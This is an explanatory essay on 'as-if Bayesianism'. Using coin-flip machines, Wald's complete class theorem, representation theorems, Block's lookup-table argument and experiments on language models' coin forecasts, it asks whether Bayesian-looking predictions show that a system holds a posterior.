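# As-if Bayesianism: whether predicting well amounts to representing a posterior

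## What would it mean for a system to hold a posterior?

Bayesian inference is a method for revising degrees of belief in light of evidence. Thomas Bayes's essay on the subject was published in 1763, after his death, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later developed the idea into a systematic theory. The theory began as an account of how people ought to reason. Over the past few decades, as Rescorla relates in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), cognitive scientists have increasingly used it to describe how minds actually perceive, move and navigate. Computer scientists now use it to describe neural networks too.

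A system can make exactly the predictions that Bayes' rule prescribes even if nothing inside it looks like a probability. Such a system is at least as-if Bayesian, meaning that its outputs match those of Bayesian inference, however it produces them. Whether it also performs inference and whether it has anything that deserves to be called a belief are separate questions. A simple example with a coin illustrates both.

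### The coin

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown bias θ, the probability that it lands heads on any one flip. This bias is an objective feature of the coin. A degree of belief, or credence, is also called a probability, but it belongs to whoever is guessing and need not match the bias. In Rescorla's example, someone who takes a coin to be fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads, even though the coin's actual chance of landing heads is 0.3. Priors and posteriors, when they describe a believer, are credences.

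The prior is the set of probabilities assigned to the hypotheses before seeing the data. Each possible value of the bias θ is a hypothesis. Because θ can take infinitely many values, the probabilities are assigned to ranges of θ using a curve called a density. The probability of a range is the area under the curve over that range. For a uniform prior, the curve is a flat line at height 1, so ranges of equal width are equally probable. For example, θ has a one in ten chance of lying between 0.2 and 0.3, and the same chance of lying between 0.8 and 0.9.

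Now flip the coin n times and count s heads. The likelihood is the probability of these data under each hypothesis. A head has probability θ and a tail has probability 1 − θ, so any particular sequence with s heads has the likelihood

θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s).

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. This yields the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data:

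p(θ | data) = [(n + 1)! / (s! (n − s)!)] × θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s).

Statisticians call this curve Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). Before the first flip, it is the flat line, Beta(1, 1). As flips accumulate, it narrows around the observed share of heads.

To forecast the next flip, take the forecast that each hypothesis makes, which is simply θ, and average these forecasts with the posterior as the weight. The average comes to

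P(next flip is heads) = (s + 1) / (n + 2),

and tails gets the remainder. These two numbers make up the predictive distribution. The formula is Laplace's rule of succession, and *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) traces its derivation from a uniform prior to his work of 1774. It gives 1/2 before any flips, 2/3 after a single head, and 11/12 after ten heads in a row, where the bare frequency of heads would have stood at 1 from the first flip onwards.

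Rescorla insists on distinguishing Bayes' theorem from conditionalisation, which the phrase "Bayes' rule" tends to blur together. Bayes' theorem relates probabilities to one another at a single time. Conditionalisation is a change in a believer over time. On learning the evidence, the believer replaces the old credence in a hypothesis with the credence that the hypothesis previously had conditional on that evidence. Everyone accepts that the theorem holds of the coin, so the dispute about a given system is whether anything inside it conditionalises.

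Choosing an answer from a posterior requires a loss, a number measuring how bad an output is once the truth is known. Suppose that seven of ten flips came up heads and the prior was uniform. If the loss is the squared distance from the true bias, the best single estimate of θ is the posterior's mean, 0.667. If only an exact hit counts, the best estimate is the posterior's peak, 0.7. For forecasts the usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 2/3 for heads has a loss of about 0.41 if heads comes up and 1.10 if tails does. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) goes through the standard proof that, averaged over coins drawn from the prior, no forecaster has a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian predictive distribution. So a system that reaches the minimum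 expected log loss gives the Bayesian forecasts, however it got there.

The last definition concerns memory. The likelihood depends on the flips only through s and n. Ten flips can contain seven heads in 120 different orders, all of which lead to the same posterior. The pair (s, n) is therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the hypotheses. It is also minimal, since it keeps nothing else. The full list of flips is sufficient but not minimal, because it also keeps their order, which has no bearing on θ. The posterior can itself serve as a minimal sufficient statistic. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to text prediction. For the coin, anyone who knows the prior can compute the posterior from (s, n), and (s, n) from the posterior.

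### Four machines

Imagine four machines that watch the same flips and give the same forecasts.

The table machine contains a list that pairs every possible history of flips, up to some maximum length, with a number. To forecast, it finds the entry for the history so far and outputs the number beside it, which is 0.6 for heads, heads, tails. The machine does no arithmetic, though whoever compiled the list may have done a lot of it.

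The record machine stores every flip in order. For each forecast, it counts the heads (s) and the flips (n) from the beginning, computes (s + 1)/(n + 2), and then discards everything except the record.

The counting machine stores only two numbers, s and n. A head adds one to both, a tail adds one to n, and the forecast is the same fraction. The stored numbers are the same after heads-tails as after tails-heads, so the order can't be recovered from them.

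The grid machine stores a weight for each of many possible biases, starting with equal weights. After a head, it multiplies each weight by the corresponding bias, and after a tail, by one minus the bias. It then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to one. Its forecast is the average of the biases under these weights. With the five biases 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each weight starts at 0.2, and a single head changes the weights to 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. The forecast is then 0.66, compared with the exact value of 0.667. A hundred evenly spaced biases give 0.66665. The forecast stays close to the exact value as long as the posterior is wide compared with the gaps in the grid, and a finer grid can always keep it close for longer.

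Of the four, the counting machine has the best-known counterpart in research. Ortega and colleagues draw it as a diagram of states, each labeled with a count of heads and a count of tails, with arrows for the two outcomes. Paths that contain the same flips in a different order meet at the same state, so the diagram forms a lattice. They then trained a small recurrent neural network, which has a memory that it updates at each step, on sequences of ten flips from coins of varying bias. When they plotted the network's memory states along two main directions, the states formed a very similar lattice, even though the network was not explicitly trained to count. But Ortega and colleagues point out that this kind of training does not force a network to keep only the minimal statistic, and that networks with different starting points can end up as different machines. The lattice is good evidence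 about that network, but it does not show that every system with Bayesian forecasts makes them by counting.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing an information-processing system, and his terms are now the usual ones for such cases. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure the system uses to reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the hardware. Ku and colleagues apply this scheme to language models. They put Bayesian models at the computational level and add that such a model can be useful even when the system only roughly approximates it. The four coin machines have the same computational description but different algorithms, and any of them could run on cogs, transistors or nerve cells. A Bayesian model can therefore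 fit a system's behaviour without showing which of the four algorithms the system uses, and that is most of what people want to know when they ask whether it holds a posterior.

### Why one forecast does not reveal a posterior

A forecast is not enough to determine the posterior, because very different posteriors can have the same mean.

| Flips so far | Forecast for heads | Standard deviation of the posterior | Probability that the coin favours heads | Forecast after one more head | Forecast after one more tail |
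|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 | 0.667 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.692 | 0.615 |
| 67 heads in 100 | 0.667 | 0.05 | over 0.999 | 0.670 | 0.660 |

Seven heads in ten flips and 67 in a hundred both give a forecast of 2/3, but the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the posterior around its mean, is nearly three times as large in the shorter run. This difference doesn't affect the current forecast, but it does affect how far the next flip moves it. Another head raises the forecast to 0.692 in the shorter run and only to 0.670 in the longer one. The difference also matters for other decisions, such as whether to bet a large sum that the coin favours heads. The bettor has good reason to hesitate after ten flips and hardly any after a hundred.

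Experiments that test language models on coin flips have the same limit. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models of the 2024 generation a hundred flips one at a time, and recorded the probability each model gave to heads after every flip. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to the middle, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Because each reading was a single number, Samanta and colleagues could compare it only with the mean of the Beta posterior. They note that a model's full posterior over the coin's bias, if it has one, cannot be recovered from that number.

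In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in which the coin's bias switched from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through a hundred flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating reproduced the general shape of the models' forecasts but not the detail. A variant that discounts older flips, in effect keeping counts that decay, fit better, in some cases almost perfectly. This is a finding about outputs, and a sufficiently large table of the same numbers would also fit them. Gupta and colleagues ask only whether the forecasts behave in a Bayesian way, and expressly do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

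### Four claims

To say that a system "has" a posterior may mean any of the following, and the claims get stronger as the list goes on.

1. The system's outputs match those of Bayesian inference.
2. The information that fixes the posterior is present inside the system.
3. The system encodes that information in a form that it can use.
4. The system uses it as a probability.

All four machines have matching outputs, by construction. Requiring that the information be present is nearly as undemanding. The record machine meets this condition because it stores every flip. Even the table machine meets it in a weak sense. Its entries for seven heads in ten flips and for 67 in a hundred contain the same number but sit at different places in the list, so an observer who saw which entry the machine had reached could work out the posterior, though the observer would have to do all the calculation.

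Encoding requires more, because the system's own later steps must be able to use the posterior without going back to the raw data. It does not require an explicit list of probabilities. Rescorla (2024) observes in the encyclopedia entry *Bayesianism* that a system can assign a hypothesis the probability 0.6 without containing the numeral 0.6. An explicit list is usually impossible, since there are infinitely many ranges of θ and each has its own probability. A system can instead encode the posterior implicitly, through a few parameters, a pattern of random sampling or a set of dispositions that fixes all the probabilities at once. The counting machine is therefore a serious candidate for encoding a posterior, because two numbers fix the whole Beta curve. The grid machine comes closer to an explicit list, though only for the biases on its grid.

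Another criterion is how the system uses its numbers. Using a number as a probability means at least weighting the forecasts of rival hypotheses by it, revising it by the likelihood when new data arrive, and combining it with whatever loss applies. The grid machine does the first two at every flip, but it does nothing with losses because nobody built it to. The counting machine does none of the three in any obvious way. Its two numbers determine the probability that the coin favours heads, but it has no procedure for calculating that probability from them.

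A system can have a hidden quantity available without using it well. In another test, Samanta and colleagues showed language models a series of film ratings by an unseen user of one of four types, and asked for both the user's type and the rating the user would give another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but their rating forecasts did not reliably improve to match. Some shortfall from the Bayesian benchmark was to be expected, since the benchmark used the full distribution of ratings for each type and the models saw only the averages. The test compares two outputs and does not measure the models' internal states, but it does suggest that correctly naming a hypothesis is poor evidence that the hypothesis is guiding the forecast.

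Realists about a Bayesian model think it describes, at least approximately, states and steps inside the system, while instrumentalists think it only summarises how inputs map to outputs. Rescorla is a realist about many Bayesian models of the mind because of what they explain, but he does not extend this realism to every device that responds to chance. He remarks that one can build a machine whose outputs are sensitive to how often a biased coin lands heads, and that it need not have credal states, which are internal states that assign degrees of belief to hypotheses. The table machine supports his point. The grid machine provides about as strong a case for realism as such a simple device could, because the weights, multiplication and averaging in the Bayesian description all correspond to something the machine does. The counting machine is the hard case, because it is not obvious whether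 two tallies and a fraction can amount to a credal state.

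## Can almost any sensible behaviour be described as Bayesian?

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved that, under certain conditions, any way of making decisions is what Bayesian inference would prescribe for some prior, unless an alternative does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Statisticians call this result the complete class theorem. No alternative improves on the counting machine in this way, so the theorem would let us assign it a prior and a posterior without deciding what its two tallies amount to. But we could do the same for many other things, including some that nobody would credit with beliefs, so the theorem doesn't settle the machine's case.

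### Wald's theorem with two coins

Suppose a coin is either heads-heavy, landing heads three times in four, or tails-heavy, landing tails three times in four. A guesser sees one flip and then names the kind of coin, with a loss of 1 if wrong and 0 if right. A decision rule assigns an answer to each possible observation. A rule's risk in a given state of the world is its average loss when that state is the true one. Each rule here has two risks, one for each kind of coin.

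| Rule | Risk if heads-heavy | Risk if tails-heavy | Prior probabilities of heads-heavy for which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Always name heads-heavy | 0 | 1 | 3/4 to 1 |
| Always name tails-heavy | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1/4 |
| Name the side that did not come up | 0.75 | 0.75 | none |

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Naming the side that came up dominates naming the other side. The remaining three rules are admissible, even the two that ignore the flip, because nothing can improve on a risk of zero. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it, which gives the theorem its name.

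We can plot each rule as a point, with its risk for the heads-heavy coin on the horizontal axis and its risk for the tails-heavy coin on the vertical axis. Good rules lie towards the bottom left. A guesser can also pick between two rules at random, and the risks of such a mixture lie on the straight line between the two points. The achievable risks therefore form a convex shape, meaning one with no dents. Here it is a rhombus with the four rules at its corners, and the admissible rules are the points on its two lower-left sides.

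A random mixture of rules can dominate a rule that no single rule in the mixture dominates. Suppose the guesser sees no flip and may decline to answer, for a loss of 0.6. Neither fixed answer dominates declining, since each has a risk of 1 if the coin is of the other kind. But choosing between the two answers with equal probability dominates declining, because its risk is 0.5 in both states.

A prior enters the picture as a slope. If the prior probability of the heads-heavy coin is π, the average risk of a rule is

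π × (risk if heads-heavy) + (1 − π) × (risk if tails-heavy).

All points with the same average risk lie on a straight line with slope −π/(1 − π). If that line starts below the rhombus and slides outwards, the first point it touches is the rule with the lowest average risk, which is the Bayes-optimal rule for that prior. With π at 1/2, the line touches the corner (0.25, 0.25). Rougier (2017) proves the two-state theorem with a similar picture in *Statistical Decision Theory*. The slope of a line that touches the shape at an admissible rule's point, without crossing the shape, gives a prior for that rule.

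The argument works for any finite number of states, with one dimension for each. If the rule at a point x is admissible, no achievable point improves on x by lowering at least one risk and raising none. The achievable points and the improving points are therefore two convex sets that do not overlap, and a standard theorem of geometry guarantees a flat surface between them. A weighted sum of the risks is constant on this surface. None of the weights can be negative, because the improving points extend without limit towards lower risk in every dimension, and a negative weight would eventually put some of them on the other side of the surface. The weights form a prior once they are rescaled to sum to one. Since x lies on the surface and no achievable point lies below it, x has the lowest average risk under that prior.

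These are averages over plans made in advance, but Rougier also proves that when there are finitely many possible actions, a guesser can find the best plan by waiting for the observation and then taking the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

Even in this small example, the theorem guarantees a prior but not a unique one, because many lines fit at a corner. Naming the side that came up is best for every prior probability of a heads-heavy coin from 1/4 to 3/4, so an observer could not narrow that range even by watching the guesser forever. Across the range, the posterior probability of a heads-heavy coin after one head runs from 0.5 to 0.9.

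### Admissible rules with strange priors, or none

Suppose a forecaster has to give a probability p that a coin will land heads. The two states are heads and tails, and the loss is (1 − p)² after a head and p² after a tail. Always forecasting zero gives the worst possible loss after a head but none after a tail. Every other forecast has some loss after a tail, so none dominates zero. But if the prior probability of heads is π, the best forecast is π. Zero is therefore optimal only under a dogmatic prior, one that gives no weight to a possible state. In the picture, the achievable risks now end in a smooth curve that flattens out where it meets the axis, and only a horizontal line touches it there. Rougier's version of the theorem guarantees a prior that is positive in every state. That holds when the risk set has flat sides and finitely many corners, as the rhombus does, but fails for this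 forecaster.

With infinitely many states, an admissible forecast may not be optimal under any prior. Suppose the coin's bias can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, and a single forecast is scored in the same way. A forecast of zero is still admissible, because for any positive forecast p, zero is closer to the truth when the bias is below p/2. But an average of biases that are all above zero is also above zero, so zero is not the best forecast under any prior. It is only the limit of the best forecasts under a series of priors concentrated ever closer to zero.

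Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, survey decades of attempts to repair the theorem for such cases, each with its own technical conditions. A textbook example is using the sample average to estimate the centre of a bell curve. The average is the limit of Bayes-optimal estimates as the prior widens, but it is not strictly Bayes-optimal for any prior. Charles Stein showed that a limit of Bayes-optimal rules can even be inadmissible, as happens when the sample averages are used to estimate several such centres at once.

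Duanmu and Roy's own solution is to allow priors built with infinitesimals, numbers that are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. They also relax admissibility, excluding a rule only if some rival beats it by at least a fixed margin in every state. A rule with finite risks then passes this weaker test exactly when, under some such prior, its average risk is at most infinitesimally above the minimum. This holds for every statistical decision problem, with no conditions on the model or the loss. For the forecaster who always says zero, the prior is concentrated on an infinitesimal bias. A broader definition of a prior therefore makes it even easier to describe behaviour as Bayesian.

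Duanmu and Roy also show that if the range of states is compact (for a range of numbers, bounded and including its endpoints) and the risks vary continuously with the state, every rule that passes the weaker test is Bayes-optimal under an ordinary prior. A coin whose bias can be anything from 0 to 1 inclusive meets both conditions, but the resulting prior can still be absurd. For example, a machine might estimate the bias as the observed frequency of heads, with squared error as the loss. After only tails it estimates 0, which is the posterior mean only if the posterior excludes every other bias. After only heads it estimates 1, which is the posterior mean only under the same condition. So the machine is Bayes-optimal only under priors that put all their weight on coins that always land the same way. Under those priors, seven heads in ten flips has probability zero and the posterior is undefined,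 yet the machine still estimates 0.7. The Bayesian description therefore accounts for the machine's estimates only after unbroken runs.

Statisticians can get exactly the bare frequency by using an improper prior, a curve with infinite total area. The curve 1/(θ(1 − θ)) gives this result once both sides have come up, but it is not a set of probabilities that anyone could hold.

### Beliefs and losses trade off

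Wald's theorem takes the loss as given. Someone studying an animal or a network usually has to work out the loss too, and cannot separate it from the prior using choices alone. For each kind of coin, a Bayesian choosing between the two multiplies the prior probability of that kind, the likelihood of the flips, and the loss from wrongly naming the other kind, then names the kind with the larger product.

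Suppose one guesser has a prior of 1/2 that a coin is heads-heavy, and loses 2 for missing a heads-heavy coin but only 1 for missing a tails-heavy one. Another guesser has a prior of 2/3 for heads-heavy and loses the same amount for either mistake. Before any flips, probability times loss favours heads-heavy by 2 to 1 for both guessers. Each flip multiplies both guessers' products by the same likelihoods, so they give the same answer after every possible run. But their posteriors differ. After a single tail, the first gives the heads-heavy coin a probability of 0.25 and the second gives it 0.40.

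The trade works for any number of states. If we multiply the prior in each state by any positive number, divide the losses in that state by the same number, and rescale the new prior to sum to one, the choices don't change. So when the losses are unknown, any prior that gives every state some weight can explain the same choices. Forecasts scored by a known loss are more informative than choices.

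The same problem affects attempts to measure belief through bets. Imagine someone who is indifferent between winning a pound if the coin is heads-heavy and winning a pound if it is tails-heavy. If a pound is worth the same to her in both cases, her probability for heads-heavy is 1/2. If it is worth twice as much to her when the coin is tails-heavy, her probability is 2/3. A utility measures how good an outcome is, and economists call utilities that vary in this way state-dependent. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) on this difficulty. The standard methods for deriving probabilities from preferences assume that utilities do not depend on the state, so they cannot correctly represent agents whose utilities do. Meacham and Weisberg think these agents arguably include people.

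### Any objective can become a posterior

One can choose the likelihood as freely as the prior and the loss. In *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) argue that for any computation one can find a generative model (a prior together with a likelihood) under which the computation implements probabilistic inference. They call this problem model indeterminacy.

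A system that minimises a loss is easy to describe as Bayesian. The function e raised to the power of minus the loss is largest where the loss is smallest, and if the total area under it is finite, rescaling turns it into a probability density. Minimising the loss then means choosing the most probable value. Squared error gives a Gaussian, or bell curve, and absolute error gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak. The condition on the area is mild, though it rules out a loss that levels off over an unlimited range. Penalties become priors in the same way. Engineers often add the sum of the squared parameters to a model's loss to keep the parameters small, which is equivalent to giving them a Gaussian prior.

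Lippl and colleagues work through the example of a pedestrian judging the speed of an approaching car. Suppose cars on this road usually do 20 mph, the pedestrian's measurement is 30, and a positive number a expresses how unreliable the measurement is. A sensible rule of thumb is to take the weighted average

[a/(1 + a)] × 20 + [1/(1 + a)] × 30,

which comes to 25 when a is 1 and 22 when a is 4. Nobody needs probability theory to come up with this. Yet it is exactly the Bayesian estimate for a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and a Gaussian measurement error with variance a. It is also the Bayesian estimate if both variances are a hundred times larger, in which case the posterior is ten times as wide. The rule of thumb takes uncertainty into account, and it still does not settle which posterior the pedestrian has, if there is one.

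The counting machine can be treated the same way. Its forecast, (s + 1)/(n + 2), is a weighted average of the observed frequency and 1/2, and the weight on 1/2 shrinks with more flips. An engineer who had never heard of Bayes might get the same formula by adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to stop early forecasts from being too extreme. The uniform prior correctly describes the formula whatever the engineer had in mind. Adding five of each would amount to a Beta(5, 5) prior.

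Looking inside a system may not settle whether it is Bayesian. Lippl and colleagues point out that a step that computes the slope of an objective can equally count as computing the slope of a posterior, so even a full record of the steps may fit both descriptions. Some supporters of the view that the brain is Bayesian, such as the neuroscientist Karl Friston, embrace this and hold that every objective is fundamentally about probability. Lippl and colleagues grant that this position is consistent, but they object that a non-probabilistic account could also explain anything it predicts.

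### From "can be represented as" to "has"

Philosophers met a similar difficulty in the theory of rational choice. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities and utilities together from preferences alone. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, his method treats rain as more probable for that person. Given enough such comparisons, and preferences that satisfy certain conditions, the probabilities and utilities can be given numerical values. One condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to prefer tea to water. Meacham and Weisberg give the general form of these representation theorems. If an agent's preferences satisfy the conditions, the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, with a single probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and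 unit.

Many authors have taken the probability function in such a theorem to be the agent's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg reply that one can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now thinks a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities as before, even though they no longer match his beliefs.

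A mind could be in this condition unless beliefs and desires are tied to preferences by some psychological law or by the meaning of the words, and the theorem does not assume such a tie. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if the tie is an empirical claim, the evidence is against it. People regularly act against their own judgement, and many would sooner leave the room than brush away a cockroach they know to be harmless. Beliefs are linked to fear, perception and memory as well as to choice. If the tie is a stipulation, Meacham and Weisberg find the resulting notion of belief uninteresting. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise holds that nothing in these theorems indicates that the constructed function must match anyone's degrees of belief.

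Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, had already challenged the inference on different grounds in 2000. Preferences that fit a probabilistic representation also fit representations in which the degrees of belief break the laws of probability, so long as the rule for combining them with utilities changes to compensate. For example, squaring probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.36 and 0.16, which do not sum to one. An agent with these squared values as its degrees of belief will still make the same choices if it takes their square roots before weighing its options.

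How much this matters depends on whether the two representations differ in more than notation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper by the philosopher Edward Elliott, proposes an account of when two such representations are equivalent. The squares look like a change of notation, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. If so, Zynda's point is a stronger objection to claims about the exact form of a system's credences than to the claim that it has credences at all. The Holmes case is harder to dismiss, because the constructed probabilities don't correspond to anything in his head, in any notation.

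Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* gives the most extreme example. One could describe a lectern as a rational agent that "believes" it is in the best place in the world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett objects that this description adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew the lectern would not move. In Wald's terms, the lectern follows a constant rule, like the guesser who always names the heads-heavy coin, and that rule is admissible. Dennett contrasts a realist view, on which having a belief is an internal matter of fact like having a virus, with an interpretationist view, on which it is more like having style. Representation theorems provide an interpretation, but a realist would need to find an internal state in the lectern to say it has beliefs.

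### What a Bayesian description can exclude

Bayesian descriptions are easy to find, but once the loss is fixed, Wald's theorem excludes dominated behaviour. For example, naming the side that did not come up is not the best choice under any prior. If the possible biases are the grid machine's 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then always forecasting zero is also excluded, because always forecasting 0.1 is closer to every possible bias. These exclusions depend on the loss, since a guesser who wanted to be wrong would do well to name the other side. As Rougier notes, the comparison also assumes that the rules take about the same resources to compute, so a brain or a chip short of time may have good reason to use a dominated rule.

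The more flips someone observes, the more extreme a prior is needed to describe a constant rule as Bayesian. A Bayesian with equal losses for both errors who names the heads-heavy coin whatever ten flips show needs prior odds of at least 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, in its favour, because ten straight tails are that much more probable with the other coin. Anyone with independent reason to think the prior is moderate can reject the Bayesian description.

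Fixing the likelihood rules out more behaviour, even with a free choice of prior. If the flips are independent and the bias never changes, a Bayesian's forecasts cannot depend on the order of the flips, and seeing a head can never lower the forecast for another head. A gambler who thinks tails is due after a run of heads is therefore not Bayesian about such a coin under any prior. A forecaster that gives older flips less weight, a pattern Gupta and colleagues found in language models, is not Bayesian about it either. If the likelihood can also be chosen freely, both can be described as Bayesian. The gambler's forecasts suit cards drawn from a pack without replacement, and giving older flips less weight suits a coin whose bias drifts.

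The obvious remedy is to fix the prior, the likelihood and the loss before looking at the behaviour. Some researchers do this by requiring the optimal prior, which matches the true frequencies in the environment. Lippl and colleagues report that humans and other primates come close to this standard when combining cues of differing reliability, but often miss it when detecting signals, perhaps because they misjudge how frequent the signals are. But they reject the standard as a definition of probabilistic representation, because a pedestrian who learned about traffic in a city may misjudge the speed of cars on a country road while reasoning correctly from the wrong prior. Outside the laboratory, it is also often unclear what the optimal model would be.

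These are good objections to equating Bayesian with optimal, but a prior can be fixed in advance without being optimal. A researcher can estimate it from a system's choices in one task and hold it constant in the next. Samanta and colleagues fixed a uniform prior for their coin test, and the language models' forecasts departed from the resulting benchmark in ways that a prior chosen afterwards might have hidden. Unlike the beliefs attributed to the lectern, a Bayesian model that succeeds with a prior fixed in advance has predicted behaviour that could have turned out otherwise.

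## Could a lookup table pass for a Bayesian?

A Bayesian model with its prior fixed in advance can fail, so its success is informative. But the table machine would pass every such test on runs up to the length its list covers, because whoever compiled the list put the right forecasts in it. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this sort in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to attack the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. His argument applies equally to the view that a system performs Bayesian inference if its forecasts are Bayesian.

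### Block's conversation machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block considers a test lasting an hour. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. In some of these strings, every second sentence is a sensible reply. Block imagines that a large and clever team lists all the sensible strings, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

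Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. Psychologism requires only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, however good the resulting behaviour. It allows that Martians could reason by quite different methods from ours and be just as intelligent.

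The table machine has the same design as Block's, with flips in place of sentences. Someone may have used Bayes' rule to compile its entries, but they would have done so before the machine received any flips. Block compares his own machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves to the other, so that the brilliance of the games comes entirely from the grandmasters.

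Block adds that a machine with the same list would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing is of the most elementary sort. This reason makes the argument harder to apply to coins, where even the correct calculation is elementary. The counting machine adds and divides, which is hardly richer than searching a list. Block thinks intelligence needs a certain richness of processing but admits he can't say much about what this richness is. His argument gives good reason to deny that Bayesian forecasts are enough for inference, but it sets no threshold that the counting machine clearly meets.

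A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Even if that is right about conversation, the explanation doesn't work for the coin, because the table machine gives exactly the same forecasts as the other three machines on every run that its list covers. Any difference between them on those runs must be internal.

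### What size rules out

Block himself raises the objection that the list would be too large. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list needs about 10^1500 strings. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 10^400 for conversations of only a hundred words, drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand.

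The coin has 2^n possible histories of n flips, so a table for every history of up to N flips, including the empty one, needs 2^(N + 1) − 1 entries. But the forecast depends only on the number of heads and the number of flips, and there are only (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 possible pairs of these.

| Longest run covered | Entries in a table over histories | Entries in a table over pairs of counts |
|---|---|---|
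| 10 flips | 2,047 | 66 |
| 39 flips | 1.1 × 10^12 | 820 |
| 300 flips | 4 × 10^90 | 45,451 |

At four bytes per entry, the table over histories of up to 39 flips takes 4.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. For 300 flips, it would need tens of billions of times as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe. So a device that gives exact forecasts throughout runs of 300 flips is not using a table over histories, though it could easily be using one over pairs of counts, which takes less than 200 kilobytes.

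Block thinks his argument holds even if the machine is too large to build, because a single logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that a smaller version might be feasible. The team could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or store the strings as a branching tree so that shared openings appear only once. They could also combine a few trees with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. None of this would make the machine more intelligent, since it is designed "to substitute memory for intelligence".

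A defender of the behavioural view might also require that the system respond sensibly without needing exponentially more resources. Block replies that this concedes psychologism, because it restricts the processing inside the system. He also finds the requirement ambiguous. Some tables pass if a system only has to postpone the exponential growth until after the test, but people may fail if a system has to avoid it altogether.

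The coin machines raise the same difficulty. The 39-flip table stays manageable in size for a short test, though it only postpones the explosive growth. Requiring systems to avoid such growth altogether would exclude some that plainly calculate with probabilities. A grid machine, for example, needs 100 weights to cover one unknown bias at 100 points, but 10^20 to cover ten biases that may depend on one another. Size is therefore more useful as evidence about a particular system than as part of a definition of inference. A network too small to contain a table must be making its predictions some other way.

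### A table over counts

Suppose we replace the counting machine's fraction with the 45,451-entry table. The new machine still counts heads and flips, but it looks up the forecast instead of calculating it. Its stored counts are the same as before after every flip, and they determine the same posterior.

It would be odd if this replacement turned inference into something else. Intel's Pentium processor used a lookup table in its division circuit, and in 1994 users discovered that missing entries made some of its answers wrong. They complained that the chip divided badly, so they still took it to be dividing. If the counting machine performs inference, this hybrid should count as performing it too.

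One could equally argue that neither the hybrid nor the counting machine represents a posterior. The hybrid never compares possible biases, and it would need a new table for a new prior. The counting machine is similarly limited, because the 1 and the 2 in its fraction build in the uniform prior. Neither can output the probability that the coin favours heads without an extra formula or an extra column in the table. Unlike the table machine, though, both do update a summary of the data after each flip. A sceptic can still call this bookkeeping, and Block's argument doesn't show that it is anything more.

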